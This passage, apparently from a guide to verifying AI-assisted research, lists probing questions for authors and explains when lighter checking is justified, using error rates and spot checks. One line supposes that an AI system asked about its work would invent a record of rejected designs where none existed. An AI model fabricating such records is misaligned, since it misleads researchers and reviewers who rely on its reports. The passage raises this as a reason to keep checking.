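| Where does this number in the abstract come from? | The author can't trace it back to the raw data. |
| What does this cited paper show? | The author repeats the sentence in the draft. |
| Which check found a mistake? | None did, and nobody tested whether the checks could find one. |
| Which assumption worries you most? | "None." |
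| What did you leave unchecked? | "Nothing." |

The questioner should choose the number and the cited paper on the spot, because an author can rehearse an explanation of the main result. It is fair to let the author consult the log, since few people remember every decision in a project that took months, and a careful author may be nervous. A good answer to the last question might be that the author opened the 12 references the argument depends on and only a random 30 of the others.

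A reviewer who can question the researcher only in writing can ask for the log and the code instead. An AI system could answer most of these questions fluently, but if no record of rejected designs existed, it would have to invent one.

### When light checking is reasonable

Many tasks don't need this procedure. If a researcher asks for ten possible titles and uses one, the result is fully visible and a poor title does little harm. The same is true of a rough graph that only the researcher will see, or a first search of a literature that someone will later search properly. It is sensible to accept such output without a real check, even though doing so is uncritical delegation.

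For repeated tasks, a researcher can use the log to decide when to check less. Suppose they have carefully checked 60 scripts that reformat survey files and found no serious errors. The rate of serious errors is then probably below 5%. If a missed error would take two hours to fix, skipping the check adds at most about six minutes of rework per script on average, so a 15-minute check is no longer worthwhile. If the error could end up in a published estimate and waste 500 hours of other people's time, skipping the check could waste up to 25 hours per script on average, so the check is still worthwhile.

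The 60 clean scripts are evidence only about that kind of task, with that model and similar data. If the task, model or data changes, the count starts again. It also helps to keep checking one script in ten at random, because a researcher who stops checking won't notice if the error rate rises.
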